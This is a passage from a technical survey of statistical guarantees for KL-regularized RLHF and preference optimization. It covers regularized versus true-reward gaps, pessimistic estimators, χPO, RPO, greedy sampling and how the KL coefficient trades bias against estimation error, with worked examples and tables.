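Up to constants and other logarithmic factors, the first stage needs e^B·D²·log N/β² comparisons and the second needs e^B·log N/(βε), where rewards lie between 0 and B. The factor e^B has the same origin as 1/γ in the bound for linear rewards. The coverage coefficient D² compares the largest squared disagreement between two candidate rewards on any response with their average squared disagreement under π_ref. Both rewards are measured relative to a baseline for each prompt.

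The first stage only needs to bring the reward error below β on every response. After that, the intermediate policy gives each response at least e⁻⁴ times the probability that π_s gives it, for every π_s between π*_β and the final policy. Data from the intermediate policy can then control the variance in the gap formula without D², so coverage adds to the sample size instead of multiplying it. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each stage needs about 10,000 comparisons, ignoring the factor e^B·log N. If coverage multiplied the second stage's sample size, that stage would need 1,000,000.

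The theorem assumes that the developer can find the maximum-likelihood reward and compute its optimal policy exactly. It also requires D² to be finite, so π_ref must provide some information about every direction in which candidate rewards differ.

These results concern only the regularized gap. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* bounds both gaps for the same algorithm, which fits a reward to comparisons by maximum likelihood and then uses the policy that exactly maximizes the KL-regularized objective for that reward. The paper combines several reference models into one, but its results include the case of a single reference. It assumes bounded rewards, a finite set of candidate rewards, and good coverage of every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference. With high probability, the regularized gap is O(1/n) and the true-reward gap to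 π*_β is O(1/√n).

The rates agree with the expansion above, but the constants in the theorems are less reliable. Raising one response's reward lowers the probability of all the others, but one step of the proof treats each response's probability as if it depended only on that response's own reward. The true-reward theorem also contains an unspecified constant, and the proof shows that this constant grows like 1/β as β falls.

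### Strong and weak regularization

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyze both sides of the transition for a fixed dataset. They consider S prompts and A responses, with no features linking the responses. The learner sees a noisy reward for each sampled response, so their theorems don't directly cover comparisons between responses. C denotes the coverage coefficient of π*_β.

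Their algorithm averages the observed rewards of each response and subtracts a penalty that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations. It then outputs the optimal policy for these pessimistic scores. Up to logarithms, its regularized gap is at most

SAC/(βn) when β is above about √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) when β is below it.

Ji and colleagues call the two cases large and small regularization. When regularization is large, the curvature of the penalty makes the regularized gap grow with the square of the reward error. When it is small, the penalty is too weak relative to the reward error to have this effect, and the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, as it does without a penalty.

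The table sets SAC = 100 and drops all constants and logarithms.

| β | Bound with n = 10,000 | Bound with n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With 10,000 samples, the transition is at β = 0.1, where both formulas give 0.1. Lowering β further doesn't raise the bound. With 100 times more data, the bound shrinks by a factor of 100 in the top two rows but only by a factor of 10 in the bottom row, because there the larger dataset has only just reached the transition, after which the 1/n rate begins.

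The table holds SAC constant, but C depends on β. In the earlier example with three answers, where π_ref gives the full plan 9% of the time, C is 1.6 at β = 1, 10.4 at β = 0.1 and 11.1 at β = 0.01. Lowering the penalty in a single problem therefore raises the bound more than the table shows. For rewards between 0 and 1, Ji and colleagues note that C is at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1.

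They also prove lower bounds that match in both regimes up to logarithmic factors. These require β to be below about 0.36, so they don't apply to the top row. The proofs use a different kind of hard problem for each regime. When the penalty is strong, π*_β gives substantial probability to many responses, and the learner has to estimate all their rewards. Errors of size Δ on a large share of A equally likely responses produce a total gap on the order of Δ²/β. With about n/A observations per response, the learner cannot reliably detect reward differences smaller than about √(A/n), so the gap is about A/(βn).

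When the penalty is weak, the hard problems have many tied best responses. A developer who cares only about reward may pick any one of them, but π*_β keeps them all in their reference proportions, even as β approaches zero. Suppose 10 of 30 equally likely responses are tied for best. A policy that always gives one of them has a coverage coefficient of 30, but the coefficient of π*_β approaches 3. A bound in terms of C therefore needs an extra factor to offset the smaller coefficient, which is how the number of responses A enters the weak-regularization rate. Ji and colleagues contrast this with the standard problem without a penalty, where the optimal rate for a single prompt is √(C/n) and has no separate factor of A.

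### Learning online and greedy sampling

The same contrast appears in online learning, where regret is the sum of the gaps over T rounds. If the regularized gap in round t is about 1/t, the regret grows like log T and is about 10 after 10,000 rounds. If a gap falls only like 1/√t, the regret grows like √T and is about 200 after 10,000 rounds.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a regret bound on the order of d·log(N·T)/β without any coverage assumption. Here N is the number of candidate rewards, and d is their eluder dimension, which measures how often new data can differ from what earlier data predicted. Their optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose estimates are uncertain, so that the policy tries them more often. They prove the theorem for noisy rewards but expect known techniques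 to extend it to comparisons.

Optimism and pessimism both depend on uncertainty estimates that take a lot of computation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the 1/ε and log T rates can be achieved without either. Their greedy learner fits a Bradley–Terry reward r̂ by maximum likelihood and uses the optimal policy for r̂ directly. In the online setting, it compares a response from this policy with one from π_ref in every round.

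In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner may stop trying a good response after a few unlucky observations. The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy of the form π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, the ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β), so every response that π_ref can produce keeps at least a fraction e^(−1/β) of its original probability.

This protection weakens quickly as β falls, and the guarantee with it. For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues require at least

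(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C₀ · log(N/p)/ε

comparisons to reach a regularized gap of ε with probability at least 1 − p. The coefficient C₀ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from π_ref, and is 1 when the data match π_ref exactly. The factor before C₀ is about 120 at β = 1 and 1,800 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, it is about 80 billion if rewards span the range from 0 to 1.

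Greedy training may need less data than that number. The proof uses e^(1/β) to bound the ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under π_ref, but this ratio also can't exceed one over the response's probability under π_ref. If there are only two answers and π_ref makes them equally likely, the ratio is at most 2 at any β. This second limit helps little for long texts, because each one has a tiny probability. In simulations with six responses and β = 1, greedy and optimistic learners had similar regret, with the greedy total slightly higher.

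Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from the greedy regret bound. For comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, the new bound is on the order of (1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(N·T). They explain the argument most fully for noisy rewards. By round t, the learner has sampled from t − 1 earlier policies, which are all reweightings of π_ref. The probabilities that any two such policies assign to a response differ by at most a factor of e^(2/β), so the squared error on the old data also bounds the error under the new policy, up to that factor. Averaging over the earlier rounds bounds this error by roughly e^(2/β)·log(N·T)/t, and summing over t gives the extra factor of log T.

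The bound for an optimistic algorithm has no exponential factor, but it depends on the eluder dimension d. Wang and colleagues give this bound as the smaller of d/β and √(dT), up to logarithms, so the two regimes that Ji and colleagues found for a fixed dataset also appear online. The greedy bound is better when e^(2/β)·log T is less than d. Over 5,000 rounds, this requires d to exceed about 63 at β = 1, 465 at β = 0.5 and 4 billion at β = 0.1.

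They also ran the greedy and optimistic methods on a small synthetic problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards, observing noisy rewards and varying β from 2 down to 0.0005. The greedy method had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the optimistic method did better when the penalty was very weak. They attribute the reversal to greedy policies that concentrate on an inferior response and rarely sample the alternatives.

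## What it takes to guarantee true reward from a fixed dataset

The fast rates apply to the regularized gap. Guarantees for true reward are harder to obtain, especially when the dataset is fixed and no new comparisons can correct a reward model that overrates rare responses. Such guarantees usually bound J(π†) − J(π̂), the true-reward gap to a comparator π†, and differ mainly in which policies the data must cover.

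### When the highest estimated reward is a mistake

Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that fits a linear reward by maximum likelihood and then always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. They construct a problem with four responses in which this learner's expected loss of true reward is at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons it has.

For the sleep question, one feature records whether an answer makes a false medical claim, and its true weight is −1. The other records formatting, and its true weight is 0.1.

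| Answer | True reward |
|---|---|
| Formatted, with the claim | −0.9 |
| Plain, with the claim | −1 |
| Plain, without the claim | 0 |
| Formatted, without the claim | 0.1 |

In all but one of the n comparisons, labelers choose between the two answers that contain the claim, which provides information only about formatting. In the last comparison, a labeler sees the two plain answers and picks the one with the claim 27% of the time. When that happens, the only evidence about medical claims favors them, and maximum likelihood gives the claim a large positive weight. The learner then gives the formatted answer with the claim, which is worth 1.0 less than the best answer. With a large dataset, the expected loss is therefore about 0.27, and adding more comparisons between the two answers that contain the claim doesn't reduce it.

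Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to consider every weight vector that is consistent with the data. Let e be the bound on the data error from the first section, (C/γ)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n). The learner keeps all weight vectors θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂)) is at most e, and scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over this set:

Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, z⟩ − e·√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where z = E[φ(x,a)] − v.

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's responses, and v is a baseline feature vector. The learner chooses the policy with the highest score.

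In the example, let the baseline be the plain answer without the claim. The factor √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) is then about 1 for formatting and √n for the medical claim. Because e shrinks like 1/√n, the deduction for formatting shrinks to zero as n grows, while the deduction for the claim stays the same. With high probability the true weights are in the set, so the answers with the claim score at most −0.9 and −1, and the learner avoids both.

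The general proof is short. Measure J relative to the baseline as well, and write

J(π†) − J(π̂) = [J(π†) − Ĵ(π†)] + [Ĵ(π†) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest score. The third is not positive either whenever the set contains the true weights, since Ĵ is then a lower bound on J. That leaves only the amount by which the score understates the comparator. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with a larger constant C,

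J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · √(z†ᵀΣ⁻¹z†),

where z† is the comparator's value of z. The coverage of every other policy has dropped out. A learner that maximizes the estimated reward has no such protection, because its third bracket is the amount by which r̂ overrates the policy it chose.

Zhu and colleagues also show that this rate is the best possible up to a constant factor. If the coverage factor of the best policy is at most Λ, then for large n and more than six features, no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times Λ·√(d/n).

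### The same pessimism with a penalized score

Xiong and colleagues use linear rewards and the same deduction, but they keep the KL penalty and measure the result on the penalized objective. Their learner maximizes estimated reward minus the deduction minus β·KL(π‖π_ref). When Σ is invertible, and up to constants, their bound is

J_β(π†) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · √(z†ᵀΣ⁻¹z†).

The right side is the same as in Zhu and colleagues' theorem, but the left side now contains regularized values. Setting π† = π*_β bounds the regularized gap at a rate of 1/√n, slower than the 1/n rate in later work. The comparator must be a regularized optimum for some linear reward, so a policy that always gives the best answer doesn't qualify. Converting the bound to true reward adds the comparator's penalty, β·KL(π†‖π_ref).

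The theorem does say something useful about true reward when the comparator is π_ref itself. If the baseline v is the average feature vector of π_ref, then z† is zero and so is the right side. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so its regularized value equals its true value. With high probability, therefore,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) + β·KL(π̂‖π_ref).

Training cannot make the model worse than the reference, however poor the data. Xiong and colleagues point out this safeguard for the penalized objective, and it also holds for true reward when the comparator is the reference.

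They also analyze a version that subtracts a separate deduction from each response's reward. Developers can pass the resulting scores directly to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The bound is looser because the average of the deductions is at least as large as the deduction for the average feature vector, and this version also loses the safeguard.

### Distance from the reference is a poor measure of uncertainty

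Zhu and colleagues' estimator is hard to apply when the reward model is a neural network. They mention InstructGPT's KL penalty for moving away from the original policy as one practical substitute, and they present their analysis as a theoretical rationale for it. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose.

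Two very different policies can incur about the same KL penalty. For example, one policy might always give an answer that π_ref gives 55% of the time. Another might follow π_ref 90% of the time and otherwise give a strange answer that π_ref produces once in 10,000 responses. Both have a KL divergence from π_ref of about 0.60. But in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons (20,000 responses), the first policy's answer appears about 11,000 times and the strange answer about twice.

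The chi-squared divergence separates the two policies. Huang and colleagues define it as

D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½·E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²],

and use the related coverage coefficient

C(π) = E_π[π/π_ref] = 1 + 2·D_χ²(π‖π_ref).

This coefficient averages the probability ratio over the policy's own responses, so it never exceeds the maximum ratio used earlier. It is 1.8 for the first policy and about 101 for the second.

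Let Δ(x,a,b) be the error in the estimated reward difference between responses a and b, and let ε be the root mean square of Δ when both responses come from π_ref. Training on comparisons controls ε. For any policy π,

E[|Δ(x,a,b)|] ≤ ε·√C(π), with a from π and b from π_ref.

The proof uses Cauchy–Schwarz again. The average error over π equals the average over π_ref of the error multiplied by π/π_ref. This is at most ε times the root mean square of π/π_ref, which is √C(π). In the example, the bound for the second policy is more than seven times the bound for the first.

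With linear rewards, the feature-based factor is at least as good as the χ² divergence. If the compared responses come from π_ref and the baseline is its average feature vector, the same inequality shows that zᵀΣ⁻¹z is at most D_χ²(π‖π_ref) when Σ is the average over that distribution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their technique doesn't exploit structure in the reward class, such as features that responses share, but they don't need to assume that the reward is linear.

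### χPO

Huang and colleagues build the chi-squared divergence into a method called χ²-Preference Optimization, or χPO. It modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues from the first section, which writes the reward as β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. χPO replaces the penalty with

β·D_χ²(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

For the optimum under this mixed penalty, the reward equals β·φ(π/π_ref) plus a constant, where the link function is now

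φ(z) = z + log z.

The training objective is otherwise almost the same. The learner chooses the policy that maximizes the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the comparisons, where the reward gap is the winner's β·φ(π/π_ref) minus the loser's. The method also clips this gap to [−2R, 2R], where true rewards lie in [0, R].

The KL term is in the mixed penalty to keep every response's probability positive. With the chi-squared term alone, the optimum can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any KL weight greater than 0 and at most 1.

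The extra z in the link function matters when a response has a high estimated reward. At the optimum, the ratio π/π_ref can be as large as e^(R/β) under a KL penalty, but is at most 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. An error in the reward of a rare response therefore affects the χPO policy much less than it affects a KL-regularized policy.

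The main theorem makes two assumptions besides the Bradley–Terry model:

- The policy class contains the optimum for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
- For every policy in the class, the differences in β·φ(π/π_ref) between responses to the same prompt are at most V in absolute value.

Both hold, with V = 2R, if the policies are the optima for a class of rewards between 0 and R that includes r*. For a finite policy class Π, define

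s = V·e^(2R)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, χPO satisfies the following bound for all comparators simultaneously, up to constants:

J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ s·√C(π†) + β·C(π†) + s²/β.

The first term is the statistical error in the comparator's estimated reward. The second is the bias from the penalty, which discourages the learner from moving to π† even when r̂ is correct. The third is the overoptimization error, which accounts for the risk that the learner moves to responses that r̂ overrates. This error is of order 1/(βn), so it shrinks with more data and grows as β falls.

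The third term doesn't depend on the coverage of the learned policy, and this is the main achievement of the proof. By the transfer inequality, r̂ may overstate the learned policy's reward by ε·√C(π̂), which could be very large. But the penalty has already subtracted β·D from that policy's score, where D is its chi-squared divergence from π_ref. Since C(π̂) = 1 + 2D,

ε·√(1 + 2D) ≤ ε + β·D + ε²/(2β).

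The penalty cancels the part that grows with D. A KL penalty can't do this in general, because a policy with a small KL divergence can have a very large D.

Setting β = s/√C(π†) makes the three terms equal, so they sum to 3s·√C(π†), which falls at a rate of 1/√n. This choice requires knowing the comparator's coverage in advance. If s = 0.01 and C(π†) = 2, the best β is about 0.007 and the sum is about 0.042. A larger bias raises the sum to 0.215 at β = 0.1, and a larger overoptimization error raises it to 0.116 at β = 0.001.

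The factor e^(2R) in s is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, as does 1/γ in the linear bound.

The guarantee also depends on preferences coming from a reward. Without that assumption, a natural goal is to find a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which π_ref covers such a policy well, with a probability ratio of at most 2. They prove that every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, however many comparisons it uses.

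### Two rare responses that the data miss

Huang and colleagues compare χPO with DPO using an example with four responses. For the sleep question, with n comparisons, the responses are as follows.

| Answer | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Reward in the wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, sound advice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Excellent plan | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| False medical claim | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
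| Irrelevant reply | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the two reward columns is correct. For large n, there is about a 13.5% chance that neither the excellent plan nor the false claim appears in any comparison. Both columns then fit the data equally well, and the learner may select the wrong one.

No algorithm can reliably compete with the excellent plan here, because nothing in such a dataset distinguishes the plan from the false claim. The plan's coverage coefficient is 2n, while always giving the short advice has a coefficient of 2. A good method should come close to the short advice's true reward of 1/2.

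DPO with the wrong reward produces the policy π_ref·exp(r̂/β)/Z. The probability of the false claim divided by the probability of the short advice is

e^(1/(2β))/n.

This ratio equals 1 at β = 1/(2·log n), and it is larger for any smaller β. The policy then gives the short advice at most half the time, so its true-reward gap to that advice is at least about 1/4, no matter how large n is. As β approaches zero, the gap approaches 1/2. (The paper's displayed bound prints e^(1/2) in place of e^(1/(2β)), but its formula for the policy gives the latter.)

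χPO gives the false claim a probability of at most about 1/(βn). Its theorem bounds the gap by the order of 1/√n + β + 1/(βn), which is of order 1/√n when β = 1/√n.

The next table gives the exact gaps to the short advice for n = 10,000, when both methods use the wrong reward.

| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0543, which is 1/(2·log n) | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| 0.109, about 1/log n | 0.0098 | 0.028 |
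| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

DPO does well in the third row, where β = 1/log n. The false claim is still rare and the policy already strongly prefers the short advice to the irrelevant reply, so the gap is only about 1/√n. The four-response problem alone therefore doesn't show that DPO fails at every β. To show that, Huang and colleagues use an extended construction in which a larger β causes too much bias.

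A second prompt shows how that can happen. Suppose π_ref gives two answers equally often, their true rewards differ by g = 1/(2·log n), and the reward model scores both correctly. DPO still gives the worse answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(g/β)). Whenever β ≥ g, the loss in true reward is therefore at least 0.27g, or about 0.13/log n. With a million comparisons, this lower bound is 0.0097, compared with 0.001 for 1/√n.

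If the same β is used for both prompts, any value up to 1/(2·log n) fails on the first, and any larger value loses at least 0.13/log n on the second. χPO can use β = 1/√n for both. In Huang and colleagues' construction, DPO also converges exponentially more slowly than χPO, even with its best β.

The four-response problem also reproduces a pattern researchers have observed when training language models with DPO, in which preferred and rejected responses both become less likely. When β is below 1/(2·log n), DPO shifts probability to the false claim from the short advice and the irrelevant reply, the only two answers in the data. χPO raises the probability of the short advice for the same values of β.

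### A test on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The reference policy was Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, after supervised training on summaries. Both methods shared a learning rate and other settings. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds. The table gives mean win rates with standard errors.

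| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally well at DPO's standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. Under longer training or a weaker penalty, DPO's win rate collapses, while χPO's changes much less. χPO's win rate still falls by more than eight points after four passes at β = 0.05.

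The comparison at equal β somewhat favors χPO, because its penalty adds a second term to the KL term. In the training runs the researchers tracked, the χPO policy also stayed closer to π_ref in KL divergence. The results therefore support the claim that χPO is easier to tune, but they don't show that it beats a well-tuned DPO. Huang and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and a GPT-4o win rate is only a proxy for true reward.

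### An adversarial reward and a supervised loss

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* keeps the KL penalty and obtains pessimism from the reward instead. Let L(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under a reward r, which is small when r fits the data well. The learner chooses

π̂ = argmax_π min_r { L(r) + η·( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) ) }.

Here η is a positive weight, and E_base is the average over a baseline policy, such as the distribution of preferred responses in the data. For each policy, the inner minimization selects a reward that fits the comparisons but gives the policy a low value relative to the baseline. If a policy puts much of its probability on responses that the data barely cover, many rewards fit about equally well, and the minimization can select one that gives those responses a low value.

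With N comparisons, β = 1/√N and a suitable η that also shrinks like 1/√N, the method satisfies

J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ [ 0.61·(1 + e^R)²·(K² + 1)·ι + KL(π†‖π_ref) ] / √N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ι² is the logarithm of the number of rewards needed to approximate the reward class, divided by δ. K measures how large the reward error can be on the comparator relative to the error on the data. If the baseline and the compared responses all come from π_ref, the transfer inequality shows that K² is at most C(π†).

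Although the algorithm uses a KL penalty, the bound thus applies to true reward and requires coverage only of the comparator. The paper contrasts this with the work of Xiong and colleagues, who include the penalty in their measure of success. With 10,000 comparisons, β is only 0.01. DPO failed completely at that value in the four-response problem, so the protection must come from the adversarial reward.

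Searching over all policies and rewards is impractical for a language model, so the paper exchanges the maximum and the minimum. The best policy for a fixed reward is then the usual regularized optimum. Expressing the reward through that policy, as in DPO, simplifies the objective to the DPO loss plus ηβ times the average of −log π(a|x) over baseline responses. The added term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating those responses. The paper calls the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

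The paper illustrates the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the policy never gives b, even if it gives c half the time. The supervised loss on the preferred response leads the policy to give a every time.

Exchanging the maximum and the minimum requires an additional condition on the reward class. For any two rewards in the class and any choice of weights, the class must contain a single reward whose objective value is at most the weighted average of theirs under every policy. A convex class, which contains every weighted average of its members, satisfies this condition. The paper gives linear rewards and Lipschitz continuous functions as examples, so the guarantee for RPO holds in the linear case.

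Huang and colleagues object that the condition, which they state as convexity of the policy class, is unrealistic for language models. They claim that without convexity, adding the supervised loss doesn't give a guarantee that depends only on the comparator's coverage. They also report that the combined method fails on their extended construction.

In the four-response problem, the reward class contains only two candidates and excludes their average. When the data omit both rare answers, the two candidates fit equally well. Their optimal policies also give the same probability to every answer in the data, so the supervised loss on preferred responses is equal too. The learner may therefore still select the wrong reward. If it does, with β = 0.01 and n = 10,000, it gives the false claim almost every time.

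The original search over policies and adversarial rewards succeeds on the same data. It scores each policy by the worse of the two candidate rewards, so shifting probability to either rare answer does not raise the policy's score. The resulting policy is the regularized optimum for the average of the two rewards, and it gives the false claim only about once in 10,000 responses. If the reward class contained that average, RPO would also select it, because the average reward's optimal policy gives the short advice a higher probability and so has a lower supervised loss.

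Huang and colleagues' objection therefore applies to the practical method, while the theorem for the original search doesn't need convexity. The average of two neural networks' rewards is generally not the output of a third network of the same size, so the convexity condition strictly fails. A large network might approximate the average well enough, but neither paper's theorems cover that case. In experiments with two Zephyr chat models, RPO did better than DPO on the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, which is evidence that the supervised loss helps in practice even where the conditions for its guarantee may not hold.

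## How the KL coefficient trades bias against estimation error

Most RLHF systems have no explicit pessimism. Developers fit a reward model, penalize the KL divergence from the reference policy, and use a single coefficient, β, to balance the reward against the penalty. Lambert reports that most implementations still use this penalty as of 2026. A large β limits the damage from errors in the reward model, but it also limits how much the policy can improve when the reward model is accurate.

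Both effects appear in the inequality derived earlier for an arbitrary comparator π†:

J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ regularized gap + β·K, where K = KL(π†‖π_ref).

### The best β shrinks as data accumulate

For a fixed β, the regularized gap is at most about c/(βn), where c collects the coverage coefficient, the size of the reward class and other constants. The true-reward gap to π† is then at most

c/(βn) + β·K.

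The first term is estimation error, which grows as β falls. The second bounds the regularization bias, which grows as β rises. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = √(c/(nK)).

Both terms then equal √(cK/n), so the bound is 2√(cK/n). It falls like 1/√n, and the 1/n rate is gone.

Suppose c = 100 and the comparator always gives a sleep plan that π_ref produces 9% of the time, so that K = 2.4.

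| Comparisons | Best β | Bound at the best β | Bound at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.064 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.0064 | 0.031 | 0.242 |
| 100 million | 0.00064 | 0.0031 | 0.241 |

At β = 0.1, a million comparisons bring the estimation error close to zero, but the bias term stays at 0.24 no matter how many more the developer collects. Lowering β reduces the bias but raises the estimation error, so even with the best β, 100 times more data improves the bound only tenfold. The developer needs 4cK/ε² comparisons to bring the bound down to a target ε.

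Liu reaches the same conclusion for sequential problems in which the learner can query a simulator. With a uniform reference policy over A actions and H effective steps, the regularized optimum is within β·H·log A of the best policy. If the penalty is used only to approximate the best policy to accuracy ε, β therefore needs to be about ε/(H·log A). Liu's sample size is proportional to 1/(ε·max(ε, β)), which becomes 1/ε² once β falls below ε. With one step, 100 actions and ε = 0.01, β has to be about 0.002, which is small enough that the 1/ε² rate applies.

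Choosing a different schedule for β can't restore the faster rate in general. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues from the previous section applies to every algorithm that learns from comparisons, including those with a KL penalty, and it rules out rates faster than 1/√n.

The same tradeoff applies online, where the regret against a fixed comparator over T rounds is at most the regularized regret plus β·K·T. If the regularized regret is c·log T/β, this bound is smallest at β = √(c·log T/(KT)), where it equals 2√(cKT·log T) and so grows roughly as √T instead of log T. Ji and colleagues show that the regularized regret itself is no longer logarithmic when β is this small. With A responses and β below about √(A/T), every algorithm has a regularized regret of order √(AT) on some problem, up to a factor of log A. For 10 responses and 10,000 rounds, that threshold is about 0.03.

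With pessimistic scores, β no longer has to be tuned to trade bias against estimation error, because the scores provide the caution that otherwise has to come from the KL penalty. For the fixed-dataset algorithm of Ji and colleagues, the bound on the regularized gap stops growing at about √(c/n) once β falls below that value. Reducing β further removes more bias without loosening this bound, so the true-reward bound approaches √(c/n), which is still a 1/√n rate.

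### When the constant explodes

The calculation above treated c as a constant, but the guarantees for greedy learners contain a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β. Suppose c = c₀·e^(R/β), where rewards lie between 0 and R. The estimation term is then useful only while e^(R/β) is smaller than n, so β can't fall much below R/log n. This makes the bias term at least about RK/log n, and squaring the number of comparisons only halves that lower bound.

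The constant in Wu and colleagues' theorem for Bradley–Terry comparisons includes the factor e^(2/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The rest of the constant is about 162 with 1,000 candidate rewards, 95% confidence and data that match π_ref exactly. The table shows the bound minimized over β for the same comparator as before, with and without the exponential factor.

| Comparisons | Best bound without the factor | Best bound with the factor | Best β with the factor |
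|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.039 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0039 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10¹² | 0.00004 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

A million comparisons guarantee almost nothing, since no gap can exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁷ comparisons.

Part of the exponential dependence on R/β comes from the proof technique, but Huang and colleagues argue that an analysis that relies on coverage of every policy can't avoid the exponential. The policy class has to contain π*_β, which can itself raise the probability of a rare response by a factor close to e^(R/β). In their two-prompt construction from the previous section, DPO's true-reward suboptimality is also on the order of 1/log n, even at the best β. The slow logarithmic rate therefore does occur on some problems, though the constants in the table may be far too pessimistic for a typical one.

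A method that needs coverage only of π*_β does better. If the best responses have total reference probability p, the coverage coefficient c of π*_β is at most 1/p for any β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the exponential bound e^(1/β) is below 1/p only when β is above 1/log(1/p). At such a β, the bias term for a comparator that gives only the best responses exceeds 1. The growth in c therefore stops before the bound becomes informative. But a greedy learner also needs coverage of the rarest response that r̂ might overrate, which may be a million times rarer than the best ones.

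### The bias for long answers

K depends heavily on the comparator. If the comparator always gives one exact response, K = log(1/π_ref(response)), which is the sum of log(1/probability) over the response's tokens. Suppose π_ref gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 1/e, or about 37%. Each token then adds 1 to K, so K = 200. At β = 0.05, the bias term βK is 10, which is ten times the whole range of rewards between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require β = 0.0005.

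Nobody needs the model to produce one exact text, though. Many wordings of a sleep plan are equally good, so let G be the set of all good responses, with total reference probability p. Let π_G be the reference policy restricted to G, with each probability divided by p. For any policy π that gives only responses in G,

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π_G) + log(1/p).

The divergence is smallest when π = π_G, where it equals log(1/p). If one response in 20 from π_ref is a good plan, K is 3.0 and the bias term at β = 0.05 is 0.15. If only one in 1,000 is good, K is 6.9 and the bias term is 0.35. Answer length now matters only through p. A developer can estimate p by sampling from π_ref and asking people how many responses are good, although estimating a very small p takes many samples.

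With several prompts, K is the average of log(1/p) over prompts, and a few hard prompts can account for much of it. If good responses have probability 0.1 on 90% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, K is about 3.5, and the hard prompts contribute about 40% of it. The comparator can instead copy π_ref on the hard prompts, which adds nothing to K but lowers the standard that the learned policy has to meet.

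The bound holds for every comparator π† at once, so the developer may use whichever gives the strongest guarantee. Apart from the regularized gap, the learned policy's true value is at least J(π†) − β·K. With β = 0.05 again, a comparator that always gives one perfect answer worth 1, with K = 200, yields a lower bound of only −9. A comparator that draws from a set of answers worth 0.9 with total reference probability 0.01 has K ≈ 4.6 and yields a lower bound of 0.67. The penalty favors kinds of answers that are good and reasonably common under π_ref over a single perfect text.

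### The linear bound is a worst case

The actual bias may be much smaller than β·K. Consider two responses with true rewards 1 and 0, where π_ref gives the better one 1% of the time. The regularized optimum loses exactly

1/(1 + e^(1/β)/99)

in true reward relative to always giving the better response.

| β | Exact bias | Bound β·K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
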